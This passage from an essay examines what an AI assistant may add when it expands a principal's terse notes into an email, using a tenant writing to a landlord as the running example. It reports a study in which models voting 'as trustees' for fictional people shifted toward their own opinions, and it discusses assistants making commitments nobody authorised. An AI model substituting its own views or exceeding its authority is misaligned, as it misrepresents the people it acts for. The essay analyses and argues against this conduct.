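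On this view, a delegate can say something the principal hasn't considered, and have it count as the principal's words, only if it follows fairly directly from the intended message. "The boiler still isn't working" easily meets this test, but the tenant could disavow "I will pay the late fee" because it doesn't. Ludwig allows an exception where the principal has given someone the power to make commitments for them, as with a general power of attorney. He also thinks silence may amount to endorsement, but only if the principal clearly knows what the delegate said and has had a chance to object.

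Jennifer Lackey, another philosopher, is more permissive. She writes mainly about groups, and argues that a group asserts something when a spokesperson with authority over the subject conveys it in that role. In her example, the tobacco company Philip Morris tells its spokesperson that the official view is that smoking is safe, no matter what. A reporter asks whether smoking causes disease X, which nobody at the company has heard of, and the spokesperson answers that it doesn't. Lackey concludes that Philip Morris has asserted this, although no member of the company has considered it.

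Lackey also distinguishes a rogue spokesperson from a bad one. A rogue speaks on a subject outside their authority, or doesn't speak as the group's representative, and the words are the rogue's own. When a bad spokesperson uses their authority carelessly, the words still belong to the group. She extends the point to individuals, who may end up accepting a settlement they didn't want if they hire a sloppy lawyer. Unlike Ludwig, she doesn't require the audience to recognise the spokesperson's role.

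Whether the tenant has promised to pay the fee then depends on how much authority the note gave the assistant. If the tenant put the assistant in charge of "the rent", the assistant is a bad spokesperson and the tenant has made the promise. If the tenant only asked it to pass on four pieces of information, it is a rogue and the tenant has not. The second reading seems much more natural, because Philip Morris gave its spokesperson a general position to defend against any question, whereas the tenant supplied particular facts.

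Marsili (2023) objects in *Group Assertions and Group Lies* that Lackey's account can't distinguish assertions from other speech acts. This matters here because the sentence about the fee is a promise, and authority to describe a situation doesn't obviously include authority to make promises about it. For example, a press officer authorized to explain a company's pay policy can't necessarily offer anyone a rise.

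Both philosophers also had human spokespersons in mind. Lackey requires the speaker to intend to convey something, Ludwig requires the exercise of agency, and it isn't clear that a language model meets either requirement. If we set that aside, their disagreement still applies, because it is about who should bear the consequences of a bad addition. Lackey's view protects audiences from principals who disown inconvenient statements, a tactic that Ludwig admits his own view makes possible. Her view makes most sense for a company that chose and trained its spokesperson. Ludwig's view is the better guide to what the assistant may write for a person who left a few words and can't read the result, even if the landlord sometimes deserves compensation for believing what it wrote.

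### Following instructions or using judgement

In politics, the same problem appears as a dispute over whether representatives should do what their voters want or what they themselves think best. Political theorists call the first kind a delegate and the second a trustee. "Instructed delegate" is clearer for the first, since "delegate" can also mean anyone who speaks for a principal. Edmund Burke argued for the trustee in a 1774 speech to the electors of Bristol. He told them that their representative owed them "not his industry only, but his judgment", and would betray them by sacrificing it to their opinion. James Madison argued for caution in the *Federalist Papers*, warning that "enlightened statesmen will not always be at the helm".

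Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, tested language models in both roles. GPT-4o wrote biographies of fictional Americans from a wide range of backgrounds, and four models, all since superseded, then voted on each person's behalf. They voted on contested policy proposals, such as raising the minimum wage, and on proposals about five topics on which experts largely agree, including vaccination and water fluoridation.

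As an instructed delegate, the model predicted how the person would vote. As a trustee, it scored from 0 to 100 how well a yes and a no would serve that person in each of six five-year periods. The researchers added up the scores for each option with a weight α between 0 and 1:

U(α) = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + α³u₃ + α⁴u₄ + α⁵u₅

The option with the higher total won. Suppose "yes" scores 40 in the first period and 70 in each of the five later ones, while "no" scores 60 and then 50. If α is 0, only the first period counts and "no" wins by 60 to 40. If α is 1, all the periods count equally and "yes" wins by 390 to 310. The researchers also used a simpler version with one short-term and one long-term score.

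They separately asked each model for its own view of every proposal, without giving it a voter to represent. The table shows how often the votes on contested proposals matched that view, with the trustee's votes weighted heavily towards the long term.

| Model | Instructed delegate | Trustee |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |

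Asking the models what was good for people moved the votes towards the models' own opinions. Average support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%. The shift was largest for people whose predicted views differed most from the model's. Agreement with the model's view rose from 19% to 62% for Republican profiles but fell from 92% to 86% for Democratic ones. Agreement also rose more for people on low incomes than for those on high incomes.

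Trusteeship had benefits too. Where experts agreed, it mostly brought votes closer to their position. For example, support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%. GPT-4o mini was an exception, because its answers on tariffs and genetically modified food changed with how the researchers phrased the proposal.

Because the voters were fictional, nobody can tell whether either role served them well. The study can't rule out that, on contested questions, the models acting as trustees were right about people's long-term interests. The instructed delegates were also guessing, since they had a biography but no instructions about the vote. The results do show that a model's idea of someone's interests can differ systematically from its prediction of what they would say. An assistant asked to do what is best for the tenant might decide that paying the fee will keep the landlord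 friendly. That may be sound advice, but the email would present the model's opinion as the tenant's decision.

The case for a trustee seems strongest when nobody can reach the principal. Suppose the landlord replies the next day and offers to halve the fee if the tenant accepts by midnight. An assistant limited to the note can't accept, and the tenant may lose the discount. The loss could be much greater in an emergency, although implied authority covers some actions. If a pipe burst, asking the daughter to let a plumber in would probably count as incidental to what the tenant wanted.

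But Burke's voters could hear what he said and replace him at the next election. An assistant's judgement is useful to the tenant because the two are out of contact, but for the same reason the tenant can't hear what it says or replace it. A principal who wants the assistant to act as a trustee can arrange this beforehand by giving it express discretion over a subject, perhaps with a spending limit. Without that, an assistant writing for someone out of reach should act as an instructed delegate on facts and commitments. It should leave out "I will pay the late fee", for example, even if it is confident that paying would be wise.

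## How to decide what may be added

Leaving out the promise about the late fee deals with only one sentence. Almost every other line of the email will also contain something that isn't in the tenant's note. Accepting or rejecting a draft as a whole is too crude, because an otherwise good email can contain one bad sentence. Even a sentence may be too large a unit. In "Sorry, I've been in hospital, but I'll pay the rent in full on the 14th", the note supports only "I'll pay the rent on the 14th". The assistant has added an apology, a private fact that doubles as an excuse, and the words "in full".

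The assistant can work through a draft in this order:

1. Split each sentence into its separate claims, requests and expressions of feeling.
2. Keep whatever the notes state or entail. Everything else is an addition.
3. Sort the additions by kind.
4. Remove any addition that is probably false, and any commitment or private fact that the principal hasn't authorised.
5. For each one that remains, weigh the chance that the principal would endorse it against the cost of being wrong.
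6. Read the whole text as the addressee would, because order and wording can suggest things that no single sentence states.

Step 2 is stricter than it looks. The note supports "I'll pay on the 14th", but "you'll have the money by the 14th" is a stronger promise, since a bank transfer may take a day or two to arrive. Adding "in full" rules out a part payment the tenant may have had in mind. Anyone who turns fragments into smooth sentences is likely to make them firmer.

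### Kinds of addition

The table lists the kinds of additions an assistant might make to the email and gives a default for each when the tenant can't review the text. In this version of the example, the landlord is called Sam.

| Kind of addition | Example | Default without review |
|---|---|---|
| Courtesies and connecting words | "Hi Sam, I hope you're well" | Add if they suit the requested tone |
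| What the notes imply | "My daughter can let someone in" | Add if the implication is clear |
| Facts from the tenant's records | The date the tenant first reported the fault | Add if current, useful and already known to Sam |
| Guessed facts about the tenant | "I've tried resetting the boiler" | Leave out |
| Reasons, feelings and opinions | "It's been an expensive month" | Leave out |
| Commitments | "I'll pay the late fee" | Leave out unless authorised |
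| Private facts about the tenant or others | The hospital stay, the daughter's phone number | Leave out unless authorised |

Courtesies such as "I hope you're well" are the safest additions because nobody treats them as information. Connecting words need more care. In "The rent will be late because the boiler is still out", the word "because" turns two separate facts into a protest. Putting the rent and the boiler in separate paragraphs is safer than joining them with any conjunction.

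Facts from records are more reliable than guesses, but being true isn't enough to justify adding them. The calendar shows a hospital stay that the tenant left out of the note. Records can also mislead, since an entry that reads "hospital, all week" might describe a relative's stay. A useful test is whether the addressee already has the fact. Sam received the tenant's earlier emails, so the assistant reveals nothing by using the name and greeting from them.

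A guessed fact can do damage even when it seems trivial. If the assistant guesses that the tenant has tried resetting the boiler and Sam passes this on, the engineer may skip the simplest repair. A guess about feelings may well be right, since most people would be fed up after weeks without hot water. But the tenant still gets to decide whether to tell the landlord, and "keep it friendly" is an instruction about phrasing, not about which feelings to report.

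Some additions belong to more than one kind. In an email about late rent, "I'm in hospital" is a fact from the records, a private fact and a reason. The assistant should apply the strictest of the defaults for those kinds.

### What the notes imply

The philosopher Paul Grice's *Logic and Conversation* (1975) is the standard account of how people mean more than they say. Grice assumed that people in conversation generally cooperate. They give as much information as the listener needs, avoid saying what they believe is false or have no evidence for, stay relevant and try to be clear. When a remark seems to fall short of this, the listener looks for a further meaning that would make sense of it, which Grice called an implicature. In one of his examples, a driver says they are out of petrol, and a passer-by replies that there is a garage round the corner. The passer-by implies, without saying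 so, that the garage is open and sells petrol, because the reply would be pointless otherwise.

"Daughter has key" works the same way. The tenant wrote it straight after "boiler still out", and it would be an odd thing to tell a landlord unless the daughter could let a repairer in. The tenant could reasonably expect both the assistant and Sam to see this.

Grice also noticed that a speaker can cancel an implicature without contradiction. The tenant could have written "daughter has key, but don't bother her, she's working". So the note doesn't entail that the daughter can let someone in, and saying that she can is still an addition. It is a good one because it fits nearly every plausible reading of the phrase. "My daughter will be there on Thursday" and "let yourself in with my daughter's key" fit fewer readings, and the second gives Sam permission to enter the flat without her. If the assistant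 had serious doubts, it could write only "My daughter has a key" and leave Sam to draw the conclusion, though that would be less clear.

Grice's reasoning is less reliable for what a note leaves out. If a carefully written letter gives no reason for late rent, that suggests the writer preferred not to give one. The same inference doesn't hold for five phrases typed from a hospital bed. The tenant may be hiding the reason, may assume that Sam knows it, or may have been tired. The assistant therefore can't assume that the tenant wants the reason kept secret, and it certainly can't assume that it may add one.

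The email will imply things that the note didn't, so step 6 covers the whole text. For example, "I'll definitely pay on the 14th this time" implies that the tenant has broken an earlier promise, even though everything except "definitely" and "this time" comes more or less from the note.

### A rule for uncertain additions

Some additions pass the first four steps and are still uncertain. A simple piece of decision theory helps with these. Let q be the probability that the tenant would endorse the addition, G the gain if so, and L the loss if not. Leaving the addition out scores zero. Including it has an expected value of

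qG − (1 − q)L

which is positive when

q > L / (G + L)

The units of G and L don't matter, because the threshold depends only on their ratio. If being wrong does four times as much harm as being right does good, the assistant needs to be at least 80% sure it is right.

| Addition | G | L | Minimum q |
|---|---|---|---|
| A guessed reason for the late rent, without review | 2 | 8 | 0.80 |
| A promise to pay the late fee, without review | 2 | 48 | 0.96 |
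| A guessed reason, with review | 2 | 0.5 | 0.20 |

These numbers are invented, but the reasoning behind them isn't arbitrary. Adding a reason makes the email a little warmer, so G is small. A wrong reason could embarrass the tenant or contradict what they tell Sam later. A wrong promise could cost them money and forfeit a legitimate argument about the boiler. If the tenant reads the draft before sending it, a wrong guess takes only a few seconds to delete.

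Suppose the assistant is 70% sure that the rent is late because the tenant's pay is late. Including this reason gains 2 if it is right. If it is wrong, the loss is 8 without review and 0.5 with review. Without review, the expected value is 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 8 = −1, so the assistant should leave the reason out. With review, the expected value is 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 1.25, so the assistant should include the reason in the draft, even though it knows no more than before.

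Review lowers the minimum q this far only if the tenant reads carefully. If they miss half of the bad guesses, the average loss is 4.25, halfway between 0.5 and 8, and the minimum q rises to 0.68. A quick glance before sending therefore justifies far fewer additions than a careful reading.

The rule can favor adding words, because leaving something out can also do harm, and G should include that harm. The note contains no request for Sam to repair the boiler. If adding a polite request saves the tenant another week without hot water, G might be 20, while the harm from an unwanted request would be perhaps 2. The minimum q is then about 0.09, and the assistant can be far surer than that, so the rule favors adding the request.

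The rule applies to each addition separately, which can hide the risk to the whole letter. If a letter has ten independent additions and the assistant is 95% sure of each, all ten clear the 0.8 bar, but about four in ten such letters would contain a mistake. To be 95% sure of the whole letter, the assistant would need to be about 99.5% sure of each addition.

Whether this matters depends on how the losses combine. If each bad addition loses 8 points and the others keep their value, the ten additions are worth 15 points on average, so including them is sensible. But sometimes one bad sentence makes Sam stop believing the rest. If the letter gains 20 points when all ten additions are right and loses a fixed amount when any is wrong, the additions aren't worth including once that amount exceeds about 30. In practice, the errors probably aren't independent. An assistant that has misjudged the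 tenant's relationship with Sam will get several sentences wrong together. This clustering raises the chance of a letter with no errors, but also makes the bad letters worse.

### Where the rule fails

The most serious weakness is that q is the model's own guess. If the model estimates the chance at 0.85 when it is really 0.6, it will include a reason whose expected value is −2. The problem gets worse when the model chooses among many possible additions. Suppose it considers twenty, each with a real chance of 0.6, and its estimates range from 0.4 to 0.85. The only additions that meet a threshold of 0.8 will be those it has overestimated by at least 0.2. A model can also mistake its own preferences for the principal's. In the study by Fulay and colleagues, for example, models voting on people's behalf moved towards their own opinions once they were told to consider what was good for people.

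When an assistant is unsure how likely the person is to endorse an addition, it can use the low end of its estimated range. If it can't tell whether the tenant is 70% or 95% likely to endorse a reason, it should use 70% and leave the reason out. This doesn't help when the assistant is confident but wrong.

Losses also fall on people other than the principal. Suppose a wrong explanation of the boiler fault would mean a loss of 2 for the tenant and 6 for Sam, who would send the wrong engineer. The bar is 0.5 if only the tenant's loss counts and 0.8 if both do. The assistant works for the tenant, but Sam is relying on the email and had no say in whether to accept the risk.

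Endorsement doesn't make a statement true either. The tenant might be delighted with "I sent the rent yesterday, so the bank must be slow", and the estimate of q could be very high, but the sentence would still be a lie. Step 4 therefore removes falsehoods before the assistant calculates anything.

Step 4 also removes unauthorised commitments and private facts, however likely the tenant is to endorse them. Setting L high arguably doesn't replace this step, because authority depends on what the tenant has communicated to the assistant, however confident the assistant is. An assistant that is 97% sure the tenant would pay the fee meets the 0.96 threshold, but that doesn't authorise it to promise payment. Sharing the daughter's phone number raises a further problem, because the tenant's endorsement wouldn't show that the daughter agrees.

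The arithmetic also favours a firm ban. Promising to pay the fee gains only half a point on average if the assistant's estimate of 97% is right, but loses 3 points if the real figure is 90%. An assistant that never makes such promises avoids that large loss when its estimates are too high, and gives up very little otherwise.

This suggests a simpler policy of "no new facts, no new commitments". The assistant wouldn't have to estimate anything, and anyone with the note and the email could check most of the result. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, writes that firm rules can make a model's actions "more predictable, transparent, and testable", but can also be "applied poorly in unanticipated situations".

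For the tenant's email, the fixed rule is too strict in some places and too loose in others. Read literally, it would stop the assistant from adding that the daughter can let someone in, although that is why the tenant mentioned the key. It would also exclude the flat number, even if Sam owned several flats and needed to know which one. But it could allow an accusing tone or an unfortunate "because", which may not add any fact that a checker would list. It could also allow an apology, which is arguably neither a fact nor a commitment.

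When nobody will review the text, it is better to apply the fixed rule to most facts and all commitments, except for clear implications, facts the addressee already has and anything the principal has authorised. The threshold then applies to the remaining choices, such as how warm to be and whether to spell out an implication. When the principal will read the draft, the threshold can also apply to guessed facts and reasons. Any proposed promise should stand out so that the principal can't approve it by accident.

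### What the developers' rules leave open

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the character and conduct that Anthropic wants from Claude, and the company uses it in training. It says Claude should interpret instructions neither too literally nor too liberally, and should attend to unstated goals and standards. For the tenant, five stiff sentences that repeat the note would be too literal, and a page about a difficult month would be too liberal. Many drafts lie between the two, including one with an apology and one without.

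The constitution's honesty rules apply to sincere assertions, so persuasive writing or role-play the user has set up doesn't count as lying. In *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, the commentator Mowshowitz gives playing devil's advocate or another character as examples of what Anthropic calls "performative assertions". These cases are easy because everyone involved knows the speaker may not mean the words.

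An email in the tenant's name fits neither category well. The words aren't Claude's sincere assertions, because it isn't describing its own rent or boiler. But Sam will take them as the tenant's sincere assertions, and doesn't know that anyone is performing. Under the constitution, Claude also shouldn't deceive third parties on behalf of the people it works for. That rules out inventing a bank delay, but it doesn't clearly rule out giving a reason that Claude thinks is 80% likely, because a sincere guess isn't a deception in the ordinary sense.

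OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that more capable models must "go beyond just interpreting the specific instructions they receive". The new version, issued on 29 October 2026, has five core values, including faithfulness to human intent. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection on how conversations, memories and other evidence should inform a model's understanding of what people want. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) adds that the guidance covers context from tools, which would presumably include a calendar.

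The assistant can use the calendar to understand the tenant's situation without telling Sam what is in it. The hospital stay explains why the assistant can't ask questions this week, and might reasonably make it more cautious, but the email doesn't need to mention the stay. An earlier version of the Spec, from October 2025, makes the same distinction in an example where a user wants a resignation letter and the model remembers that the user is saving for a home. The model raises the savings with the user before drafting anything, and leaves them out of the letter to the employer.

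Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new Spec and the old one "philosophically and practically similar". In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) told its models to consider the intent behind an instruction as well as its wording, and to assume that users want roughly what "an average, reasonable human being" would want. But a model must not pursue goals that aren't "directly stated or logically dictated by the instructions", and when it is unsure of a nonessential detail, it should leave it out. This last rule would keep the guessed reason for the late rent out of the tenant's email without any calculation.

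The Spec also ranks answers in a way that resembles the threshold rule, with a confident right answer best, no answer in the middle, and a confident wrong answer worst. When a model acts for a user whose wishes are unclear, it should minimise the expected harm from mistakes it can't undo, and OpenAI lists sending emails among the side effects that call for care. The scope agreed with the user is a firm limit, which the model must not exceed even if doing so seems to be in the user's interest. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, that agreement can be "explicit or implicit". The tenant made very little explicit in the note, so most of the difficulty is in deciding what the tenant agreed to implicitly.

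Two writing examples in the October 2025 version give different guidance. In one, a user asks for help with a Valentine's card to their husband. OpenAI approves of a reply that asks about special memories and the tone the user wants, and rejects a finished card that mentions "all the beautiful moments" the couple have shared. Its stated objection is that "a completely generic card would not really advance the conversation". A stronger objection would be that the model had no information about the marriage.

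In the other example, a bakery wants a tweet announcing 40% off all baked goods for Mother's Day. OpenAI rejects the version that merely repeats the request. One of the approved versions names cookies, croissants, cronuts and choux cakes, though the user never mentioned what the bakery sells. This makes sense in a conversation, where the model offers several versions and asks for more details, and the baker can delete any wrong items. If the tweet went out automatically, customers might ask for pastries the bakery doesn't sell. The examples are consistent if review makes a bad guess less harmful, but OpenAI doesn't give that as the reason.

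The rule on transforming text doesn't settle what may be added either. Under that rule, a model asked to translate, annotate or reformat a text should leave everything else as it is. Expanding a note changes nearly everything, so it may not count as a transformation. If it does, the rule would ban the additions the tenant needs.

When in doubt, OpenAI's models are usually meant to state an assumption or ask the user to confirm, but neither works when the tenant can't be reached. The October 2025 Spec tells the model to proceed despite some ambiguity when software uses its output directly. That could apply to an assistant connected to an email account, but another rule tells the model to be careful with emails. OpenAI suggests that the Spec's preamble should help when it is unclear how to apply the document. The goals listed there, which include empowering users and preventing serious harm,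 are too general to decide whether to apologise to a landlord.

Gaps like these also occur outside emails. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 queries that set the principles in such documents against each other, and found thousands of direct contradictions or ambiguities. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new Spec's examples have "overdetermined answers" and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The rules also describe intended behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledges that its released models don't yet fully follow the Spec.

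### The finished email

The tenant's earlier emails to the landlord begin "Hi Sam" and end "Thanks, Jo". With those and the five phrases, the assistant can write:

> Subject: This month's rent and the boiler
>
> Hi Sam,
>
> I hope you're well. I wanted to let you know that I'll be paying this month's rent late, on the 14th.
>
> The boiler still isn't working. Could you arrange for someone to look at it? My daughter has a key and can let them in.
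>
> Thanks,
> Jo

| Kept | Reason |
|---|---|
| "Hi Sam, I hope you're well." | A courtesy that suits "keep it friendly". Sam already has the name and greeting from earlier emails. |
| "I wanted to let you know that I'll be paying this month's rent late, on the 14th." | The note states the delay and the date. "This month's" is the natural reading. The wording works whether or not the due date has passed. |
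| "The boiler still isn't working." | The note states this. A new paragraph keeps it from sounding like the reason for the late rent. |
| "Could you arrange for someone to look at it?" | The note implies a request for a repair, and leaving it out could prolong the problem. |
| "My daughter has a key and can let them in." | The note states the first half and implies the second. The sentence doesn't promise a day or time. |
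| "Thanks, Jo" | The tenant's usual ending. It thanks Sam without assuming that Sam is being patient about the rent. |

The assistant considered these sentences too, and cut them:

| Cut | Reason |
|---|---|
| "I'm so sorry about this." | Many tenants would apologise, but this one may want compensation for the boiler. With G at 2 and L at 10, the bar is 0.83, and the assistant is only about 75% sure. |
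| "I'm in hospital until next week." | True, but private, and the tenant didn't include it. |
| "It's been an expensive month." | A guessed reason with nothing in the note or records to support it. |
| "I'll cover any late fee." | A commitment that the tenant hasn't authorised. |
| "This won't happen again." | A promise that the tenant may be unable to keep. |
| "I first reported this three weeks ago." | Sam has the earlier email, so this reveals nothing, but it sounds like a reproach. "Still" is enough. |
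| "It's been miserable without hot water." | Probably true, but it is up to the tenant whether to complain. |
| "She's usually home in the evenings, and her number is below." | A guess about the daughter's routine and a private fact about her. |

Apart from the courtesies, the email contains three additions: "this month's", the request for a repair and the claim that the daughter can let someone in. If the tenant is 99% likely to endorse each one, the chance of endorsing all three is about 97%. The tenant might have written a more forthcoming email. Sam could easily ask why the rent is late, and the assistant couldn't answer from the note.

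## What to do when the notes leave a gap

Suppose Sam replies the same evening and asks why the rent is late. The note doesn't include a reason, and the assistant can no longer reach the tenant. The assistant can say less, leave the point open or stop writing as the tenant, but each option has a drawback. Asking the tenant earlier would have caused less trouble.

### Asking before the principal is out of reach

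Someone typing five phrases from a hospital bed may answer two questions but probably not ten, so the assistant has to choose them well. The threshold rule for uncertain additions, with its chance of endorsement q, gain G and loss L, helps here. Without asking, the best the assistant can expect is zero or qG − (1 − q)L, whichever is larger. With an answer, it includes the addition only when the tenant wants it, which is worth qG on average. The gain from asking is the difference:

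gain = qG − max(0, qG − (1 − q)L) = min(qG, (1 − q)L)

The gain from asking is the smaller of what the assistant would forgo by leaving the addition out and what it would risk by putting it in. For a given G and L, this gain is largest when q is at the threshold, L / (G + L). The assistant should therefore ask about close calls that matter rather than everything it is unsure of. The numbers below are invented.

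| Question for the tenant | q | G | L | Gain from asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May I tell Sam you're in hospital? | 0.50 | 10 | 20 | 5.0 |
| Should I apologise for the late rent? | 0.75 | 2 | 10 | 1.5 |
| Should I ask Sam to get the boiler repaired? | 0.97 | 20 | 2 | 0.06 |

The repair matters most to the tenant, but asking about it gains almost nothing because the answer is almost certain. If each question takes one point of the tenant's effort, the assistant should ask only about the hospital and the apology. Asking about a commitment or a private fact always gains the full qG, because the assistant can't include either without permission, however sure it is.

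The tenant also has to be able to answer the question. The boiler's fault code might save the engineer a visit, but the tenant can't read it from a hospital ward. *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of software tasks, describes the opposite problem, a question such as "Can you provide more details?" that anyone can answer but that gives them little guidance.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that works on the same principle. It lists several things the user might mean, simulates the user's answer to a possible question, and estimates how much the answer would improve the result. It asks only if the improvement is worth the effort of asking and answering. In a test of household planning, it satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences. A model trained specifically to ask questions asked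 about five times as many and satisfied 44%. Another language model simulated the users, so the results don't show how much questioning real people will tolerate.

When these simulated users could easily correct the assistant afterwards, asking first often brought no benefit. The tenant can't correct anything for a week, so a question before they leave is more valuable than the same question to someone who can make corrections right away. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also found that ordinary reasoning models asked for fewer clarifications when they were set to reason harder, so an assistant still needs a rule about when to ask.

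One answer can make other questions unnecessary. If the tenant replies "just give the date, no explanations", the assistant no longer needs to ask about the hospital. *CONTRA* (2026), a method for coding assistants, reviews the remaining questions after each answer and stops asking when none of them still needs the user's input. People may also want to stop sooner. After a trial with four students, *StepWrite* added a "finish" command for users who felt they had said enough.

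Asking the principal questions can also make them check the draft less carefully. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people use a chatbot for everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment or planning a trip. The chatbot asked half of them two questions about their preferences before making a recommendation. Everyone saw three recommendations, two of which broke a requirement stated in the task. People who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied, but they spent less time checking and accepted more recommendations unchanged, including faulty ones. They were more likely to accept a mistake when a question had covered that part of the decision.

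Few people are good at spotting such mistakes. In a pilot with 21 people, six noticed a broken requirement and only one noticed a factual error. If the tenant answers several questions and then replies "looks fine", the assistant shouldn't assume they have checked every sentence carefully.

### Whether models stop to ask

The assistant also has to ask its questions before it sends the email. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tests when models check with the user. Each of its 156 short scenarios contains an instruction, some context and a proposed action, and the model can act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. "Which day will you pay?" asks for a missing fact, while "May I mention the hospital?" asks for permission to use a fact the assistant already has.

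The benchmark includes 48 matched pairs of scenarios that are meant to differ in one feature: whether the user requested the action, how much is at stake, whether it can be undone, or whether other people will see the result. In one pair, for example, one version moves a file to the Trash and the other deletes it permanently. All ten models acted far less often when the user hadn't requested the action, and the rate fell by 78 to 100 percentage points. Making an action irreversible reduced the rate by 17 to 63 points. Whether other people would see the result made almost no difference. That is worrying for an assistant that sends emails, although only 12 pairs tested this.

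Pochampally then gave the models 48 of the scenarios as tasks to carry out with tools, including one for asking the user a question. Every model asked less often than it had when judging a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite fell from 47.5% to 4.2%, and Gemini 3.6 Flash from 40.0% to 6.7%. The cause is unclear because the settings differed in several ways; for example, the models no longer saw a proposed action. Still, a developer who tests an assistant by asking "Should you send this?" may greatly overestimate how often it will check before sending.

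Agreement with human judgement can also mislead. Pochampally wrote a crude keyword rule after seeing the scenarios. It matched the majority view of three student annotators more often than eight of the ten models did, but its decision changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs.

The three models tested did much better when a written policy settled whether to act or ask, getting it right at least 97% of the time. A standing instruction such as "never agree to pay anything or mention my health without asking me" is therefore safer than relying on the assistant to judge when to check.

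The wording of a question matters too. When Pochampally answered the models' questions with a fixed "yes", 117 of 120 simple requests for permission led to the action, but only a third of the questions about timing did. The tenant can answer "May I mention the hospital?" with one word, but not "Should I mention the hospital, or wait until you're home?"

### Saying less, leaving a blank or waiting

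When the AI can no longer ask the tenant, the simplest option is to keep the message short. The finished email gives no reason for the late rent. Sam may find it a little abrupt, but that is usually better than inventing an excuse. If Sam asks directly why the rent is late, leaving out the reason no longer works.

A delegate preparing a draft can leave a marked blank. Draft One, a tool from the police equipment company Axon, writes police reports from body-camera audio and inserts prompts that the officer must fill in. A blank is much harder to overlook than a plausible guess. An officer can still fill it carelessly, but knows that the software didn't have the information. Marked blanks only work if someone completes the text before it goes out. An email to Sam containing "[reason for late rent]" would look like a mistake and suggest that there was a reason to give.

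The assistant can also postpone the point, but it must word this carefully. "I'll explain when I'm back" commits the tenant to explaining and reveals that they are away. Postponing is also useless if the matter can't wait, such as when an offer to halve the late fee expires at midnight.

Finally, the assistant can decline to answer. Not replying for an evening does little harm, but after several days Sam may conclude that the tenant is avoiding the question. An open refusal is clearer but sounds strange in the first person. The tenant presumably knows why the rent is late, so "I can't tell you why" would sound like unwillingness to explain, when in fact the assistant doesn't know the reason.

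### Speaking about the principal instead of as the principal

The assistant avoids this problem if it replies as itself:

> Hi Sam,
>
> I'm Jo's AI assistant. Jo asked me to tell you that the rent will be late and that Jo will pay it on the 14th. I don't have a reason to give you, but I'll pass your question on.

An assistant can admit that it doesn't know Jo's reasons, and it can separate what Jo wrote from what it has inferred. It can write "Jo asked me to tell you" before the payment date, which is in the note, but not before the claim that Jo's daughter can let someone in, which is an inference. For that, it could write, "Jo's daughter has a key, so she may be able to let someone in." But the email is then less personal, and Sam may wonder why Jo isn't writing.

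Andersson and Elmqvist (2026), in *From Role to Person*, would require this separation for "twin agents", AI agents that represent a particular worker's knowledge, views and style to colleagues when the worker is unavailable. They argue that a twin agent should never impersonate the worker or commit actions on their behalf.

Their main reason is that a colleague who doubts the agent can't tell what has gone wrong. The agent may have an incomplete picture of the person, the language model may have made something up, or the colleague may not know what the person thinks. If Sam received an unexpectedly angry complaint about the boiler, any of these could be the explanation. Experience wouldn't help much, because Sam rarely gets to compare the agent's statements with Jo's real views.

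Andersson and Elmqvist suggest that agents mark which statements they are relaying and which they have inferred, and cite the document behind a claim if there is one. Their argument comes from design discussions, not an experiment. It is most convincing when an agent answers open-ended questions about someone's views, and less so when it writes an email whose main points all came from that person.

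Research on meetings shows that people give weight to a stand-in's input. In *I Can't Join, But I Will Send My Agent* (Bai, Grønbæk and colleagues, 2025), 15 pairs of people met in virtual reality with a stand-in for an absent participant, Lee, to plan a weekend. The stand-in had Lee's answers to the agenda items, and the researchers triggered its responses by hand. Fourteen of the 15 pairs took Lee's preferences into account. One person switched from pizza to beef noodles after the stand-in pointed at the noodles. This helps when the preference is real, but the pairs would presumably have given an invented preference the same weight.

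In one design, absent people later watch the recording from the AI stand-in's position and answer the questions it couldn't. This is a sensible way to postpone a point, but it doesn't undo a decision the others have already made.

Resemblance seems to increase trust. Bai and colleagues describe an earlier study of 39 people in ten work teams, which compared an agent that looked and sounded like the absent colleague with one that didn't. The agent that resembled the colleague improved people's sense of the colleague's presence, their trust and their view of the decisions. That supports making an accurate agent resemble the person it represents, but the added trust also makes resemblance more dangerous when the agent is inaccurate.

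A delegate can also speak in its own voice without naming the principal. Shen, McMahan and colleagues tested this in *Can You Say This for Me?* (2026) with 16 students who discussed problems in groups of four. Each student could use a headset to privately choose a point for a virtual character called Bob to make. Bob could clarify a point briefly but couldn't answer further for the student. Eight of the 16 used Bob for something they didn't say aloud, compared with three of 16 who used an anonymous text board this way, though the difference could be due to chance. One student worried that somebody else might take credit for a good idea. This approach can't work for the tenant, since Sam needs to know whose rent is late.

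A delegate still has good reason to use "I" when the principal wants it. Interpreters normally speak in the first person so that the two parties can talk to each other directly. For someone who can speak only through a device, "she asked me to tell you" would turn every conversation into a report about them. A person may also have good reasons not to tell a landlord that they use an assistant. A ban on first-person speech would override all these people's choices to prevent errors that a delegate could often avoid by adding less to the notes.

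The better default is for the delegate to write as "I, the principal" for what the principal has supplied and clearly wants to say. When the delegate has to explain a gap, offer a guess or answer a new question, it should speak as itself. The tenant's original email can therefore stay in the tenant's first person, but the assistant should reply to Sam's question as itself. Whether Sam should also know that an AI wrote the email is a separate question.

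### Disclosing the use of AI

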